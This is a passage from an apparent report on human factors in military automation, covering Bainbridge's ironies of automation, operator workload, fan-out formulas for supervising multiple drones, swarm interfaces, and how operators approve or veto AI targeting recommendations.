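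The last premise is that an operator normally takes over because something has gone wrong, so the situation calls for unusual actions when the operator's skill and knowledge of the current state are at their lowest. Bainbridge concluded that such an operator needs to be more skilled than average and have a lighter workload than average. The premise holds for failures, but not for planned handovers or for processes that the operator can easily stop, which is often possible in a chemical plant but not in an aircraft in flight.

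Accident records show that operators sometimes take over badly from automation, but not how often. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) cites a review of major airlines that found 26 accidents between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand or work with the automation. That count leaves out the flights on which pilots took over smoothly and the accidents that automation prevented. Case studies have a similar weakness. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) used them in three fields to identify where the ironies persist, and such a search is bound to find problems more readily than successes.

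Together, the premises make a strong case that automation can leave operators with a harder job, but not that it must. Bainbridge concluded only that automating does not necessarily remove the difficulties.

### Where the extra work comes from

Some of the new work, such as monitoring, is easy to overlook because it looks like rest. In 2008 Joel Warm and colleagues reviewed studies in which people watched for rare signals and then rated the task on the NASA Task Load Index. Participants rated the workload as high, especially for mental demand and frustration, and reported more stress afterwards than before. A timeline that counts only button presses and decisions treats monitoring as no work, so it underestimates how tired an operator will be by the end of a shift.

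Setting the machine up is also work. The National Academies note that many automated systems need the operator to program them for each situation and to adjust them when it changes. For a drone, that means entering a search area, height limits, a route home and instructions for lost contact. Setup mistakes can be worse than mistakes in manual control, because the operator may not see their effects for an hour, whereas a person steering by hand usually notices an error within seconds.

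Automation can also save work at the wrong time. Earl Wiener, who studied airline pilots as they moved to computerised cockpits in the 1980s, called this "clumsy automation". A flight computer helps most during the cruise, when pilots have little to do. If air traffic control changes the runway during the descent, the pilots have to look down and enter a new approach in the busiest minutes of the flight. Automation may therefore reduce the average workload over a flight but increase the peak.

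The pilot of four aircraft could meet the same problem. A route planner saves a lot of effort on the way to the search area, but if a new air-defence battery appears, all four routes may need changing within a minute. A designer can find such cases by listing what the operator has to tell the machine at the busiest point of the mission. Operators sometimes solve the problem themselves by overriding the aid when the designer expected it to be most useful. Bainbridge quotes a 1972 observation by H. W. Sinaiko that operators let a computer assign tasks when loads were light but often overrode it when loads were heavy.

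Each difficult case that the machine passes back also costs the operator some time for catching up. Bainbridge reports that operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has just dealt with nine ordinary contacts by hand already knows which aircraft are nearby and what they have been doing. If software handled the nine, the operator starts on the tenth without that background. (Handing back a whole process raises the same problem on a larger scale.)

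Finally, commanders find uses for the time that automation saves. The National Academies point out that freeing people for other tasks is often the purpose of automation, and that those tasks then draw attention away from supervising it. For example, Hawley and colleagues list the ability to handle more threats among the benefits of automating Patriot's engagement logic. The organisation chooses to add this work, often sensibly. But a designer who promises a lighter job has to know whether the organisation will fill the saved time with more work.

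### An hour of contacts

An invented example combines these effects. An air-defence operator identifies 60 contacts an hour. Of these, 54 are easy and take 15 seconds each, and 6 are hard and take 60 seconds each. Software takes over the easy ones, but the operator still spends 5 seconds checking each answer. The hard ones now take 90 seconds each, because the operator has to catch up on the surrounding traffic first. Later the commander assigns the operator three times as much traffic.

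| | By hand | With software | With software, triple traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy contacts | 54 × 15 = 810 s | 54 × 5 = 270 s | 162 × 5 = 810 s |
| Hard contacts | 6 × 60 = 360 s | 6 × 90 = 540 s | 18 × 90 = 1,620 s |
| Total | 1,170 s | 810 s | 2,430 s |
| Share of the hour | 32.5% | 22.5% | 67.5% |

At the original traffic level, the software cuts the work by 31 per cent. Hard contacts now take up two thirds of the operator's working time, up from less than a third.

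Handling triple the traffic by hand would take 3,510 seconds, nearly the whole hour, so the software lets one operator handle traffic that a person could hardly manage alone. Yet the operator is now busy for more than twice as long as before automation, and faces 18 hard cases an hour rather than 6. The operator's total working time passes its old level at about 87 contacts an hour, so a 45 per cent rise in traffic uses up the saving.

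Peak workload gets worse even without extra traffic. If three hard contacts arrive within three minutes, the operator needs 180 seconds to handle them by hand, which just fits. With the software, the operator needs 270 seconds, and the third contact waits while the operator finishes the others.

Two of the assumptions should be tested on real operators before anyone relies on the result. If a proper check takes 12 seconds rather than 5, the saving at the original traffic level disappears. A good display might also keep the operator informed about the traffic the software is handling, so that hard contacts still take 60 seconds. The total would then fall to 630 seconds, so the display may matter as much as the software.

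An operator under pressure can also save time by not checking the software's labels, which cuts the work at the original traffic level from 810 to 540 seconds. If the software mislabels one easy contact in 50, it makes about one mistake an hour, and nobody catches it. Accepting an answer without looking at the evidence (automation bias) saves time on nearly every contact, which is one reason people gradually start doing it.

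### Lighter routine, worse failures

The best evidence on the trade-off comes from experiments that vary how much the machine does. In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined the results of 18 of them. As automation increased, routine performance clearly improved and workload fell, though that effect was weaker. Situation awareness got worse, and so did performance after the automation failed. The National Academies list this pattern among the field's main findings and call it the "lumberjack effect", because a taller tree falls harder.

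The harm was most likely when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. Those are the second and third of the four functions that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens rate separately, so designers can see where to take care. Software that marks possible vehicles on a video carries less risk of this kind than software that also picks which one to attack. The National Academies similarly expect AI that improves people's understanding of a situation to be the most useful and the least likely to put them out of the loop.

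Eighteen experiments are not many, and most of them used simulated tasks in which the automation failed more often than it would in service. Rarer failures could be more harmful. Hawley and colleagues cite experiments by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman in which more reliable automation did more harm when it failed.

Worse performance after a failure is not in itself a reason to keep a task manual. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an operator working alone mishandles 5 contacts in 100. Software mishandles 2, and its poorly prepared supervisor catches only one of those, which leaves 1 error in 100. Automation is better unless the remaining error does, on average, more than five times as much harm as each error it replaced. That is easy to imagine in air defence, where one kind of error wastes a missile and another kills a friendly crew.

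Several studies found that automation lowered operators' workload. The National Academies cite experiments in which workload fell when control passed back and forth between person and machine during the task. It also fell when operators used a "playbook", which let them call up a ready-made plan such as "search this road" and adjust it instead of programming every step. The playbook directly addresses the work of setting up the automation, and it lowered workload even in situations its plays weren't designed for.

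In older experiments that Bainbridge reviews, Ephrath and Young found that people controlled a single simple process better by hand, but that an autopilot improved control in a cockpit simulator, where there was much more to do. Bainbridge took this to mean that aids work best when the load is high. But an aid can reduce the load only if it takes over some of the operator's work. In another Ephrath study she reviews, performance got worse with a computer aid because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

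### The convoy study

A recent experiment for the US Army shows that assistance can reduce the workload of some crew members more than others. Stevenson (2025), in *Workload Distribution Across Varying Assistance Levels in Simulated Mission Drives*, describes 40 teams of six people in three linked driving simulators, with a driver and a lookout in each vehicle. Everyone searched for targets such as particular vehicles or pedestrians, and the lookouts also watched a tablet and tapped it when a described shape appeared.

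Each team made four drives of 16 minutes in random order. In one they had no help. In another the vehicles drove themselves, although the drivers had to be ready to take back control. In a third, object-detection software alerted the lookout in the lead vehicle when it found the target, and the remaining drive combined both aids. Afterwards everyone rated their workload on six scales from 0 to 100, in an updated version of the NASA index. These are the averages across the six scales:

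| Assistance | Drivers | Lookouts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 48 |
| Object detection | 40 | 49 |
| Self-driving | 31 | 48 |
| Both | 33 | 49 |

Self-driving cut the drivers' workload by about a quarter. Nothing changed the lookouts' workload ratings, so the ratings do not support Stevenson's suggestion that automation shifts work onto the lookouts.

The set-up explains most of the result. Self-driving took over the drivers' main task, but the detection software didn't relieve the lead lookout of any work, who still had to find the target in the scene, confirm it on one tablet, tap it on another and keep watching for shapes. The other two lookouts received no alerts, so their scores would dilute any benefit to the lead lookout.

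The drivers' largest drop in workload, from 58 to 39, was on the scale for the demand of monitoring their own performance, while mental demand fell only from 52 to 46. Stevenson reads this as a sign that drivers took less part in the search once the vehicles drove themselves. If so, their workload fell partly because they did less of the shared job, and the ratings do not measure how quickly they would have taken back the wheel. Only 3 of the 240 participants had served in the armed forces, and they faced no gunfire or roadblocks, so a real convoy's scores would probably differ. Design teams should measure the workload of every crew member, including those the new equipment was not meant to help.

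### The ironies of AI

Endsley argues that Bainbridge's problems all carry over to AI, and adds five that come from machine learning:

1. AI is still not that intelligent. It does well on situations like those in its training data and badly on new ones, partly because it lacks a model of cause and effect.
2. The more intelligent and adaptive the AI, the less people understand it. Its rules are not written down anywhere, and its behaviour can change as it learns.
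3. The more capable the AI, the worse people become at compensating for its weaknesses.
4. The more intelligent the AI, the more obscure it is, so people cannot easily tell where it is biased or when to use it.
5. The more natural its language, the harder it is to judge whether to trust it.

Of Endsley's five ironies, the first has become outdated fastest. Her main example is ChatGPT from early 2023, and AI systems have since become far better at reasoning and at unfamiliar problems. The other four do not depend on AI being weak, and progress could make them worse. For example, operators have fewer chances to learn how a system fails when it fails less often.

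Most of the data behind the third irony concern how people judge their own awareness. Endsley cites her analysis of 37 studies, in which people's opinion of their situation awareness had very little to do with how much they actually knew. She also cites a survey of Tesla drivers by Nordhoff and colleagues, in which 46 per cent believed that the car's Autopilot improved their awareness and 45 per cent reported more complacency. Both could be true, as Endsley points out, because a driver who is not steering has more time to look around but may also be more tempted to stop paying attention. But an operator who does not notice that their awareness has slipped has no reason to look harder, so an interface cannot rely on the operator to decide when to pay closer attention.

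Designers can partly control the second irony. A military system does not have to learn while it is in use. If its developers freeze the model between updates and tell crews what each update changed, the operator has a stable machine to learn about, although its reasoning is still hidden. But the system cannot adapt to a new enemy tactic until the next update.

Generative AI, which produces text or pictures on request, raises the same questions in staff work. In a 2024 research review, *Ironies of Generative AI*, Auste Simkute and colleagues found that it turns writers into reviewers, disrupts the order in which people work, interrupts them, and tends to make easy tasks easier and hard tasks harder. A staff officer who asks such a system to summarize 40 reports saves the time it takes to write the summary. Fluent prose makes it tempting to skip the reports, but the officer still has to read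 them to be sure that the summary omits nothing important, and reading them was probably most of the work.

People can badly misjudge how much time a tool saves them. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks allowed AI. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent. It increased their time by 19 per cent, yet afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent. The tools date from early 2025 and have improved a great deal since, so the slowdown may not apply to current ones. The misjudgement is the more useful finding for buyers of military software, because users will tell them that a new system saves time. Buyers should ask for timings as well.

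### Choosing function by function

Designers are rarely free to decide every function's assignment to a person or a machine. Hawley and colleagues borrow a scheme from Robert Bailey that sorts functions by how that decision is made. Managers decide some in advance, often without any analysis. Requirements determine others, as when policy forbids a computer to launch nuclear missiles without human consent. Some functions are too broad to assign until the designer breaks them into parts. Comparing people and machines is useful for the remaining functions, which may be a small share of the total.

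For those functions, Hawley and colleagues pass on five considerations from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens:

- how reliable the automation is
- what happens if it fails
- how it affects the operator's mental workload and situation awareness
- whether operators will trust it too much
- which skills they will lose

The answers can justify keeping a person active in a task even when full automation would in theory perform slightly better. Bainbridge similarly argues that if the operator has to follow the computer's decisions in detail, the computer must make them by a method and at a pace the operator can follow, even if a faster method exists.

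The division of work can change during use. In *adaptive* automation the machine changes its own share, for example when the operator's performance drops, while in *adaptable* automation the operator changes it. The National Academies cite a 2021 review by Gloria Calhoun in which adaptable automation generally did better on workload, performance and preference, though there were few studies. But adaptable automation can be clumsy in Wiener's sense, because an operator who badly needs help may be too busy to ask for it. A system could let the operator decide in normal conditions and step in by itself only in emergencies that leave the operator no time to choose, as the fighters' ground-avoidance system does.

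Whatever the designer hands over, the timeline needs new rows for setting up, checking, correcting and catching up, with times from real operators. In the worked case, suppose that software answers four requests in five and the pilot takes 10 seconds to check each answer. The fifth request is harder and takes the pilot 45 seconds instead of 30. The average falls from 30 seconds to (4 × 10 + 45)/5 = 17. Four aircraft then need 68 seconds of the pilot's time in each 167-second cycle, or 41 per cent, down from 67. A commander who sees that figure will probably ask why the pilot is not supervising six aircraft. Six would keep the pilot busy for 61 per cent of the time, which is still less than before, but six aircraft rather than four could then send 45-second requests at the same moment.

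## Setting how many machines one operator supervises

Fan-out is the number of machines one operator can supervise before some of them have to wait. A commander needs to estimate it when deciding, for example, whether one pilot can supervise six aircraft instead of four. Armed forces care about fan-out because drones have often needed several operators each, and they would like one operator to supervise several drones instead, according to *Predicting operator capacity for supervisory control of multiple UAVs*. A designer can make a first estimate with a short formula that uses two measurable durations, but the result is nearly always too high.

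### The fan-out formula

Neglect time is how long a machine works acceptably unattended. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to bring it back to that level. In the worked case, neglect time is 150 seconds and interaction time is 30 seconds.

The formula dates from 2003, when Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, began with the share of an operator's time that a single robot takes up:

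attention demand = interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time)

If one robot takes a fifth of the operator's time, the operator can handle five. Fan-out is therefore 1 divided by the attention demand, which simplifies to

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

With 60 seconds of neglect and 15 of interaction, fan-out is 60/15 + 1 = 5. While one machine runs unattended for 60 seconds, the operator can give four others 15 seconds each, and the added 1 counts the first machine. In the worked case, fan-out is 150/30 + 1 = 6, so the commander seems to be right.

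A designer can raise fan-out by lengthening neglect time or shortening interaction time, but changing one often changes the other. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a clever robot that takes its orders as statements in formal logic. It could work alone for longer, but writing the orders might take so long that the operator has less free time. If neglect time doubled from 60 to 120 seconds while interaction time tripled from 15 to 45, fan-out would drop from 5 to 3.7.

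### A test with 18 simulated robots

Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* tested the idea in 2004 with simulated robots searching a maze for ten targets. Each person had 18 robots, more than anyone could use, and the researchers measured how many were moving on average. Participants competed in groups of eight for cash prizes, because some earlier participants had taken their fee without trying hard.

| Type of robot | Average number active, dense obstacles | Average number active, fewer obstacles |
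|---|---|---|
| Stops at any obstacle | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces off and keeps trying | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a way round what it can see | 5.1 | 9.1 |

The same person with the same screen could keep one to nine robots busy, depending on the robots' abilities and the terrain, so a fan-out figure is meaningless without a description of the task.

Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by placing a robot at random and waiting for it to get stuck. The values were far higher than those they saw in use, because people redirected a robot when they saw it heading for a dead end and set it short trips when they did not trust it with long ones. The researchers then switched to measuring the average time a robot stayed active after a command. A developer who quotes neglect time from a machine running alone is likely to overstate it in the same way.

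A smaller display that forced people to scroll around the maze also raised the effort per robot, calculated from activity time and fan-out, by 25 to 46 per cent. But Olsen and Wood found that when people ran several robots, entering commands, which Fitts' law covers, was a minor part of the interaction. They think people spend the rest of the interaction checking which robot needs help, recalling what it was doing and solving its problem. Checking and recalling both take longer as the number of robots grows, so an interaction time measured with one robot underestimates the time each robot needs in a group.

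A high fan-out does not always mean that more work gets done. A slower robot has a longer neglect time because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. With the bouncing robots, people kept 4.4 active at the slowest speed and 1.6 at the highest, which was five times the slowest. The fastest robots together still covered about 80 per cent more distance, calculated by multiplying the number active by their speed.

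### Adding the time that machines wait

The formula assumes that the operator notices every request at once and that no two requests overlap. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With 60 seconds of neglect, 15 of interaction and 15 of waiting, one operator can supervise 60/30 + 1 = 3 machines, down from 5 without the waiting. A machine may wait because the operator is busy with another one or has not noticed that it needs help. It also waits while the operator thinks about its problem, but Cummings and Mitchell count that time as interaction.

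In the experiment that measured these waits, 12 people each supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy air defences. Nine were serving officers or cadets and nine had flown aircraft, but none had operated drones in service. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a new plan and one with 13. Three people used a table of times, three used a graphic timeline, and three used a timeline on which software also warned of busy periods and suggested changes. For the remaining three, the software armed and fired the weapons by itself unless they vetoed it within 30 seconds.

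An interaction took 82 seconds on average, a wait in the queue 35 seconds, and a wait for the operator to notice a problem 264 seconds. In the busier session, waiting for the operator to notice problems made up 72 per cent of all waiting time. Including the waits lowered the calculated fan-out, the number of machines one operator can supervise, by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the decision aid. The reduction was smallest with automatic firing.

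The timeline with suggestions did badly in the busy session. It was meant to help users avoid future overload, but it created more work because they kept trying to perfect the schedule by moving future deadlines, while overlooking aircraft that needed immediate help.

These figures are rough. Each condition had only three people, and the simulation ran several times faster than real time, so the times in seconds do not carry over to a real mission. Cummings and Mitchell also recorded a problem as unnoticed whenever an aircraft needed help and the operator was doing nothing else, so someone silently working out what to do would have counted as unaware. Much of the delay probably does happen before the operator reacts, but the study's estimate of exactly how much is unreliable.

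The new equation adds the machine's waiting time to the operator's working time, even though the operator can work on something else while the machine waits. In the example with three machines, an operator who accepted 15-second waits could keep six in rotation, because each cycle would last 90 seconds and each machine would need 15 seconds of the operator's time. The equation is best used as a strict allowance for slow service, not as proof that a fourth machine would be unmanageable.

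### Four aircraft or six?

Waiting time grows with the number of machines, so a designer cannot treat it as a constant. If neglect and interaction times vary randomly around their averages, the average wait can be calculated with a standard result from queueing theory for a fixed group of machines that share one attendant. For machines that average 60 seconds of neglect and 15 of interaction, the wait is 7 seconds with three machines, 12 with four and 19 with five. The simple formula allows five machines, but with that many, an average of one is waiting at any moment, even though the operator is idle for a fifth of the time.

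The same calculation answers the commander. The last row adds the software from the previous section.

| Aircraft | Pilot's time per request | Simple fan-out | Average wait | Fan-out with that wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 s | 6.0 | 19 s | 4.0 |
| 6 | 30 s | 6.0 | 43 s | 3.1 |
| 6 | 17 s | 9.8 | 13 s | 6.1 |

Without the software, four aircraft barely pass the stricter test and six fail it badly. With the software, six barely pass. But these are averages, and if three of the hard 45-second requests arrived at once, one aircraft would still wait 90 seconds. If a late answer can cause the loss of an aircraft or a strike on the wrong target, the limit on aircraft per operator should be based on the longest wait.

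The calculation also treats the aircraft as independent. Two aircraft searching neighbouring roads may need to avoid each other, share a radio channel or hand over tracking of a vehicle that drives from one road to the next. Three aircraft form three pairs that could conflict, and six form 15. *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations* (2020) reports that participants found three aircraft fairly manageable and more than six harder, and attributes much of the difficulty to interactions between aircraft.

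Other duties lower the limit in proportion to the time they take. A pilot who spends half the time on something else has a simple fan-out of 3 instead of 6. In the project that Dideriksen and colleagues describe, an AI agent did the flying, so the project's results would not apply to a pilot who also has to fly.

### What happened when researchers added machines

Chen and colleagues summarise many experiments in which people supervised different numbers of vehicles. Three of them, all simulations, measured both performance and workload. Trouvain and Wolf (2002) had people inspect sites with ground robots, Michael Lewis's group (2009) had them search for disaster victims, and Galster and colleagues (2006) had them select targets found by aircraft.

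| Experiment | Machines per person | Performance | Reported workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trouvain and Wolf | 2, 4 or 8 | More inspections with four than with two, but no further gain with eight | Slightly higher with four, much higher with eight |
| Lewis's group | 4, 8 or 12 | Most victims found with eight | Rose with every increase |
| Galster and colleagues | 4, 6 or 8 | Main task slightly worse with more aircraft; secondary monitoring much worse with eight | Depended more on the number of targets than of aircraft |

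Adding machines stops helping before the operator is completely overwhelmed. In the inspection study, going from two robots to four raised the number of inspections but more than doubled robots' average wait at a site, and people had trouble keeping more than two active. A buyer who wants more inspections would therefore choose four robots, but two might be better if each site needs a quick response.

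Galster's result on targets fits the formula. Two aircraft over a busy town may need an operator's attention more often than eight over empty desert. A 2004 model by Christopher Miller, which Chen and colleagues also cite, predicted that at the expected density of targets, 13 aircraft would overload even an operator whose only task was authorising weapons.

Reported ratios are usually higher when each machine needs very little attention. Cummings and Guerlain (2007) found that people could redirect up to 16 missiles in flight before their performance declined. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, concluded that an experienced operator can supervise up to 15 uncrewed aircraft, but only about three if the operator also manages each aircraft's mission and sensors. Both figures are correct for the jobs they describe, so a claimed ratio should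 come with a list of the operator's tasks. Porat and colleagues then turned to how several operators could share missions. In a team, one operator's busy period can overlap with another's quiet one.

### What the reviews of swarm interfaces found

In 2017 Hocraffer and Nam reviewed 27 papers on interfaces for controlling swarms, groups of drones that coordinate among themselves. According to Huttner and Friedrich's *Current Challenges in Mission Planning Systems for UAVs*, the review found that giving the swarm more autonomy reduced the operator's mental workload and improved situation awareness, as did letting users adapt the interface to themselves and the mission. Hocraffer and Nam recommended operating swarms above the manual level and minimizing switches between drones and tasks. They found very few guidelines that held across different uses of swarms.

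Compared with flying every drone by hand, some autonomy is bound to help awareness, because nobody can steer 20 aircraft individually and still have time to look at the whole. This is compatible with the evidence that automation makes people worse at noticing problems, and it doesn't mean that more autonomy is always better. According to Chen and colleagues, operators in an earlier report by Cummings and Mitchell wrongly destroyed more targets, the worst kind of error, with automatic firing than with less automation, even though the most automated aid had the least waiting.

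Much of the later work is at an early stage. Huttner and Friedrich found 25 relevant publications from 2017 to 2023, including 8 proofs of concept and 9 experimental evaluations.

### Commanding groups, goals and plays

The formula assumes that the operator deals with machines one at a time. Three common designs can get past this limit by letting one command serve several machines.

The simplest way for one operator to supervise more machines is to command them in groups. In *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, participants could put aircraft into teams and direct each team, while software managed the interactions within it. An operator with 12 aircraft in three teams has three things to supervise, as long as the teams stay intact. Someone has to form the teams and re-form them after losses, and a team's symbol on the map can hide a member that is low on fuel. *Characterization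 of Indicators for Adaptive Human-Swarm Teaming* describes the same trade-off. Details of each drone add to the operator's workload because the operator has to combine them into an overall picture, but people with too little information fill the gaps with their own assumptions.

Tasking by goal goes further by letting the operator state what to achieve while software works out which aircraft does what. *Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) describes such an interface, designed with fighter pilots at the German Aerospace Center. In its example, a pilot is directing eight drones against an airfield when a new missile battery appears near the runway. The software proposes two new plans and shows them beside the current one. Each plan has an expected rate of success, a score for meeting the objectives and a score for risk. Coloured icons mark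 problems such as timing, and the pilot can open an icon for details.

Goal tasking replaces eight small decisions with one large one that is harder to check. In the example, the current plan meets 60 per cent of its objectives at a risk of 80 per cent, and the display gives it a 40 per cent chance of success. That figure matches the average of 60 and 20, where 20 is the percentage not at risk. If the software does average them, a plan that met only 20 per cent of its objectives at 40 per cent risk would also score 40, although a commander might feel very differently about it. Goal tasking also takes work to set up, because pilots have to express their priorities in terms the planner can use. Chen and colleagues report that operators in a US Navy programme found this difficult, and that some could not see why the software had chosen a plan. Ernst and colleagues had not yet evaluated the interface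 with pilots when they published it.

The "playbook" that Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman proposed, described in the previous section, lies between these two. When the operator calls a play, or ready-made plan, the software fills in routes, heights and camera angles from a stored template. An operator with time to spare can set some of the details, such as which aircraft goes first, and leave the rest to the software.

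The best-known experiments used RoboFlag, a simulated game in which teams of robots try to capture each other's flag. In one by Squire and colleagues (2006), which Chen and colleagues summarise, some people could choose between an automated sequence of actions, called a play, and moving robots from point to point. They finished sooner than people without this choice, even though switching between tasks or between attack and defence still took several seconds each time. Plays work well in a game with clear rules, but a real opponent can learn to recognise them.

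Plays shift work from the mission to the preparation beforehand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that redirecting four aircraft one by one takes 120 seconds, while calling a play and checking the result takes 40. If writing and testing the play took ten minutes, eight uses would save more time than that. Even a single use could justify writing the play if it came at the busiest moment. But a play doesn't help with requests it doesn't cover, and the aircraft may surprise a crew that knows the play only by name.

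DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the largest demonstration of this approach in late 2021 as part of OFFSET, its programme to develop robot swarms for cities. One commander supervised more than 100 small ground and air robots by assigning them ready-made tactics. Julie Adams and colleagues estimated from bodily signals that the commander was overloaded about 3 per cent of the time. This is strong evidence that fan-out can exceed 100 for simple robots with good tactics, although the robots did not make decisions about killing people and the researchers belonged to the team that built the system.

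### Fighter pilots with drone wingmen

The US Air Force plans to pair fighters with uncrewed jets called Collaborative Combat Aircraft. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, reports that the service has ordered two designs, General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44, and wants at least 500 aircraft by 2032. F-22 pilots will be the first to control them from the air, followed by F-35 pilots. The number of drones each pilot will direct is still unclear, with suggested figures ranging from three to eight per fighter.

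The fan-out formula shows how different those ratios are. Suppose a pilot can spend half the time on the drones and each request takes 30 seconds. With three drones, each has to work unattended for 150 seconds between requests. With eight, each has to work unattended for 450 seconds, even with perfect timing. A drone could plausibly do that on the way to a target, but it is a great deal to expect during an air battle.

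Most work on controls has focused on touchscreen tablets in the cockpit. F-22 pilots have directed an MQ-20 drone in a mock combat mission and an FQ-44 in flight, and AI-assisted drone control has also been demonstrated for the F-35. Such trials show that the radio link and the controls work. Directing a single drone does not test fan-out, because no other drone is waiting for instructions. Tablets are also hard to use under vibration and high g, which occur when drones are most likely to need new orders.

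On 1 December 2026 Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition officer in the Air Force, told a conference on training and simulation that the service could "risk drowning people in the data" once it connected everything. He said mental load was already overwhelming operators in general. He proposed an interface like a mobile phone's, complex inside but simple to use. He also wanted people to make their mistakes in simulators first.

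Cropsey offered no measurements, but he had little reason to exaggerate a weakness in his own service's programme. The phone comparison is less convincing. A phone is simple partly because its designers decided in advance what most users want, and a mistaken tap seldom matters. A pilot deciding what to attack may need detail that a simple screen leaves out.

### Developers' ratios and the record in Ukraine

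The eight-to-one ratio came from Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35 and would benefit from selling it as a drone controller. The ratio may prove right, but it describes how many drones the company's technology would let a pilot command, not how many a pilot can supervise well in a fight. Most of the independent experiments above found that performance levelled off or secondary tasks suffered at around eight machines, and their participants were not also flying an aircraft.

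Ukraine, which has extensive combat experience with drones, has mostly used several people per drone. A crew flying small attack drones commonly includes a pilot, a navigator who watches video from a second drone, and someone who prepares the explosives. The pilot steers one drone at a time, so neglect time is close to zero and fan-out is close to one.

Software has begun to reduce the number of people needed per drone, though more slowly than the word "swarm" suggests. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal described a Ukrainian unit that used software from the company Swarmer, usually with one reconnaissance drone and two bombers. The drones coordinated with each other to determine when to strike. Three people ran the operation, which would otherwise have needed nine. That saving matters greatly to an army short of soldiers, but it still leaves one person per drone. The figures came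 from the users and the company, and nobody outside had checked them.

A buyer can compare claims like these by asking for the same figures each time: the size of the whole crew, including those who plan, launch and analyse; the number of drones in the air; how often each drone signalled for help; and the longest any drone waited for it. The test should include jamming, because a drone that loses its link or its position may need help much sooner than it did in the demonstration. If jamming cut neglect time in the worked case from 150 seconds to 60, the simple fan-out would fall from six to three, and a pilot who had started the flight with four aircraft would have one too many to supervise.

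## Designing how operators review and approve AI recommendations

A pilot controlling too many aircraft can leave requests waiting, or can save time by pressing "approve" without studying the picture. A hasty approval looks the same in the log as a careful one. An approval button gives the operator control only if the operator has time to check the recommendation, has evidence independent of the software's conclusion, and can refuse about as easily as approve.

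The first day of the US-Iran war, 28 February 2026, showed why reviewers need independent evidence. A cruise missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed at least 168 people, according to UN and Iranian officials cited in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). People briefed on the preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command had drawn up the coordinates from old intelligence that did not show the school, although the school had its own website. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November, so the public does not know whether AI put the school on the target list. Either way, a reviewer who checked the target against the same old intelligence would have found that it matched.

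Rejecting a recommendation also has to be practical. If approving takes one touch, while rejecting takes four touches and a typed reason, which add 20 seconds, an operator with a long queue will soon notice that approving clears it faster. A third button that holds the action and requests another look helps when the operator can't tell whether to approve or reject.

### Approval or veto

Researchers also use the term "management by consent" for approval before action (level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale) and "management by exception" for a timed veto (level 6). Both produce much the same result when the operator is free and attentive.

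Approval and veto designs lead to different results when the operator is busy. Suppose again that two requests arrive together, each takes 30 seconds to check, and both need answers within 45 seconds. If the software must wait for approval, the operator finishes the second check 15 seconds late. If the software acts unless the operator vetoes, it acts on the second request when the operator is only halfway through checking it.

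A countdown also has to be long enough for slow checks. If check times are normally distributed, with a mean of 30 seconds and a standard deviation of 10 seconds, a 30-second countdown is too short for half of them. A countdown of about 46 seconds (30 + 1.64 × 10) is long enough for 95 per cent of checks, but only if requests arrive one at a time.

The experiments mildly favour approval. In 2002 Heath Ruff and colleagues had people supervise one, two or four simulated aircraft, and approval generally worked better than a veto or manual control. Cummings and Mitchell's tests of automatic firing, in which targets were wrongly destroyed, also favour approval. But approval can become a formality too. Wesley Olson and Nadine Sarter reported in 2001 that airline pilots who had to accept or reject proposed flight changes often missed conflicts between those changes and their own plans, especially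 under time pressure.

Waiting for a person to approve an action is sometimes more dangerous than letting the machine act alone. *'It's not science fiction'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Michael Hiatt, technology chief of the counter-drone company Epirus, expects operators to begin in the loop and end up outside it. Hiatt has a commercial interest in this view, but a drone attack may indeed leave only seconds to respond. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives a case where intervening makes matters worse. US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer sets the angle more safely than they can.

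A designer can decide for each action whether the software must wait for the operator's approval or may proceed unless the operator vetoes it. Software can turn a camera unless the operator objects, because the operator can turn it back. A weapon release is irreversible, so it should normally wait for approval. A veto should replace approval only where a delay would probably cause more deaths than a mistake.

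### The arithmetic of alerts

How long a check can take depends on how many alerts there are, and most of them may be wrong even when the detector is good. Suppose that a detector examines 1,000 objects, of which 10 are missile launchers. It finds 95 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everything else. On average, that gives:

| | Launchers | Other objects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
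| Flagged | 9.5 | 49.5 | 59 |
| Not flagged | 0.5 | 940.5 | 941 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only 9.5 of the 59 alerts, or 16 per cent, are right. At 30 seconds each, an operator needs half an hour to review them. In general,

share of alerts that are right = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

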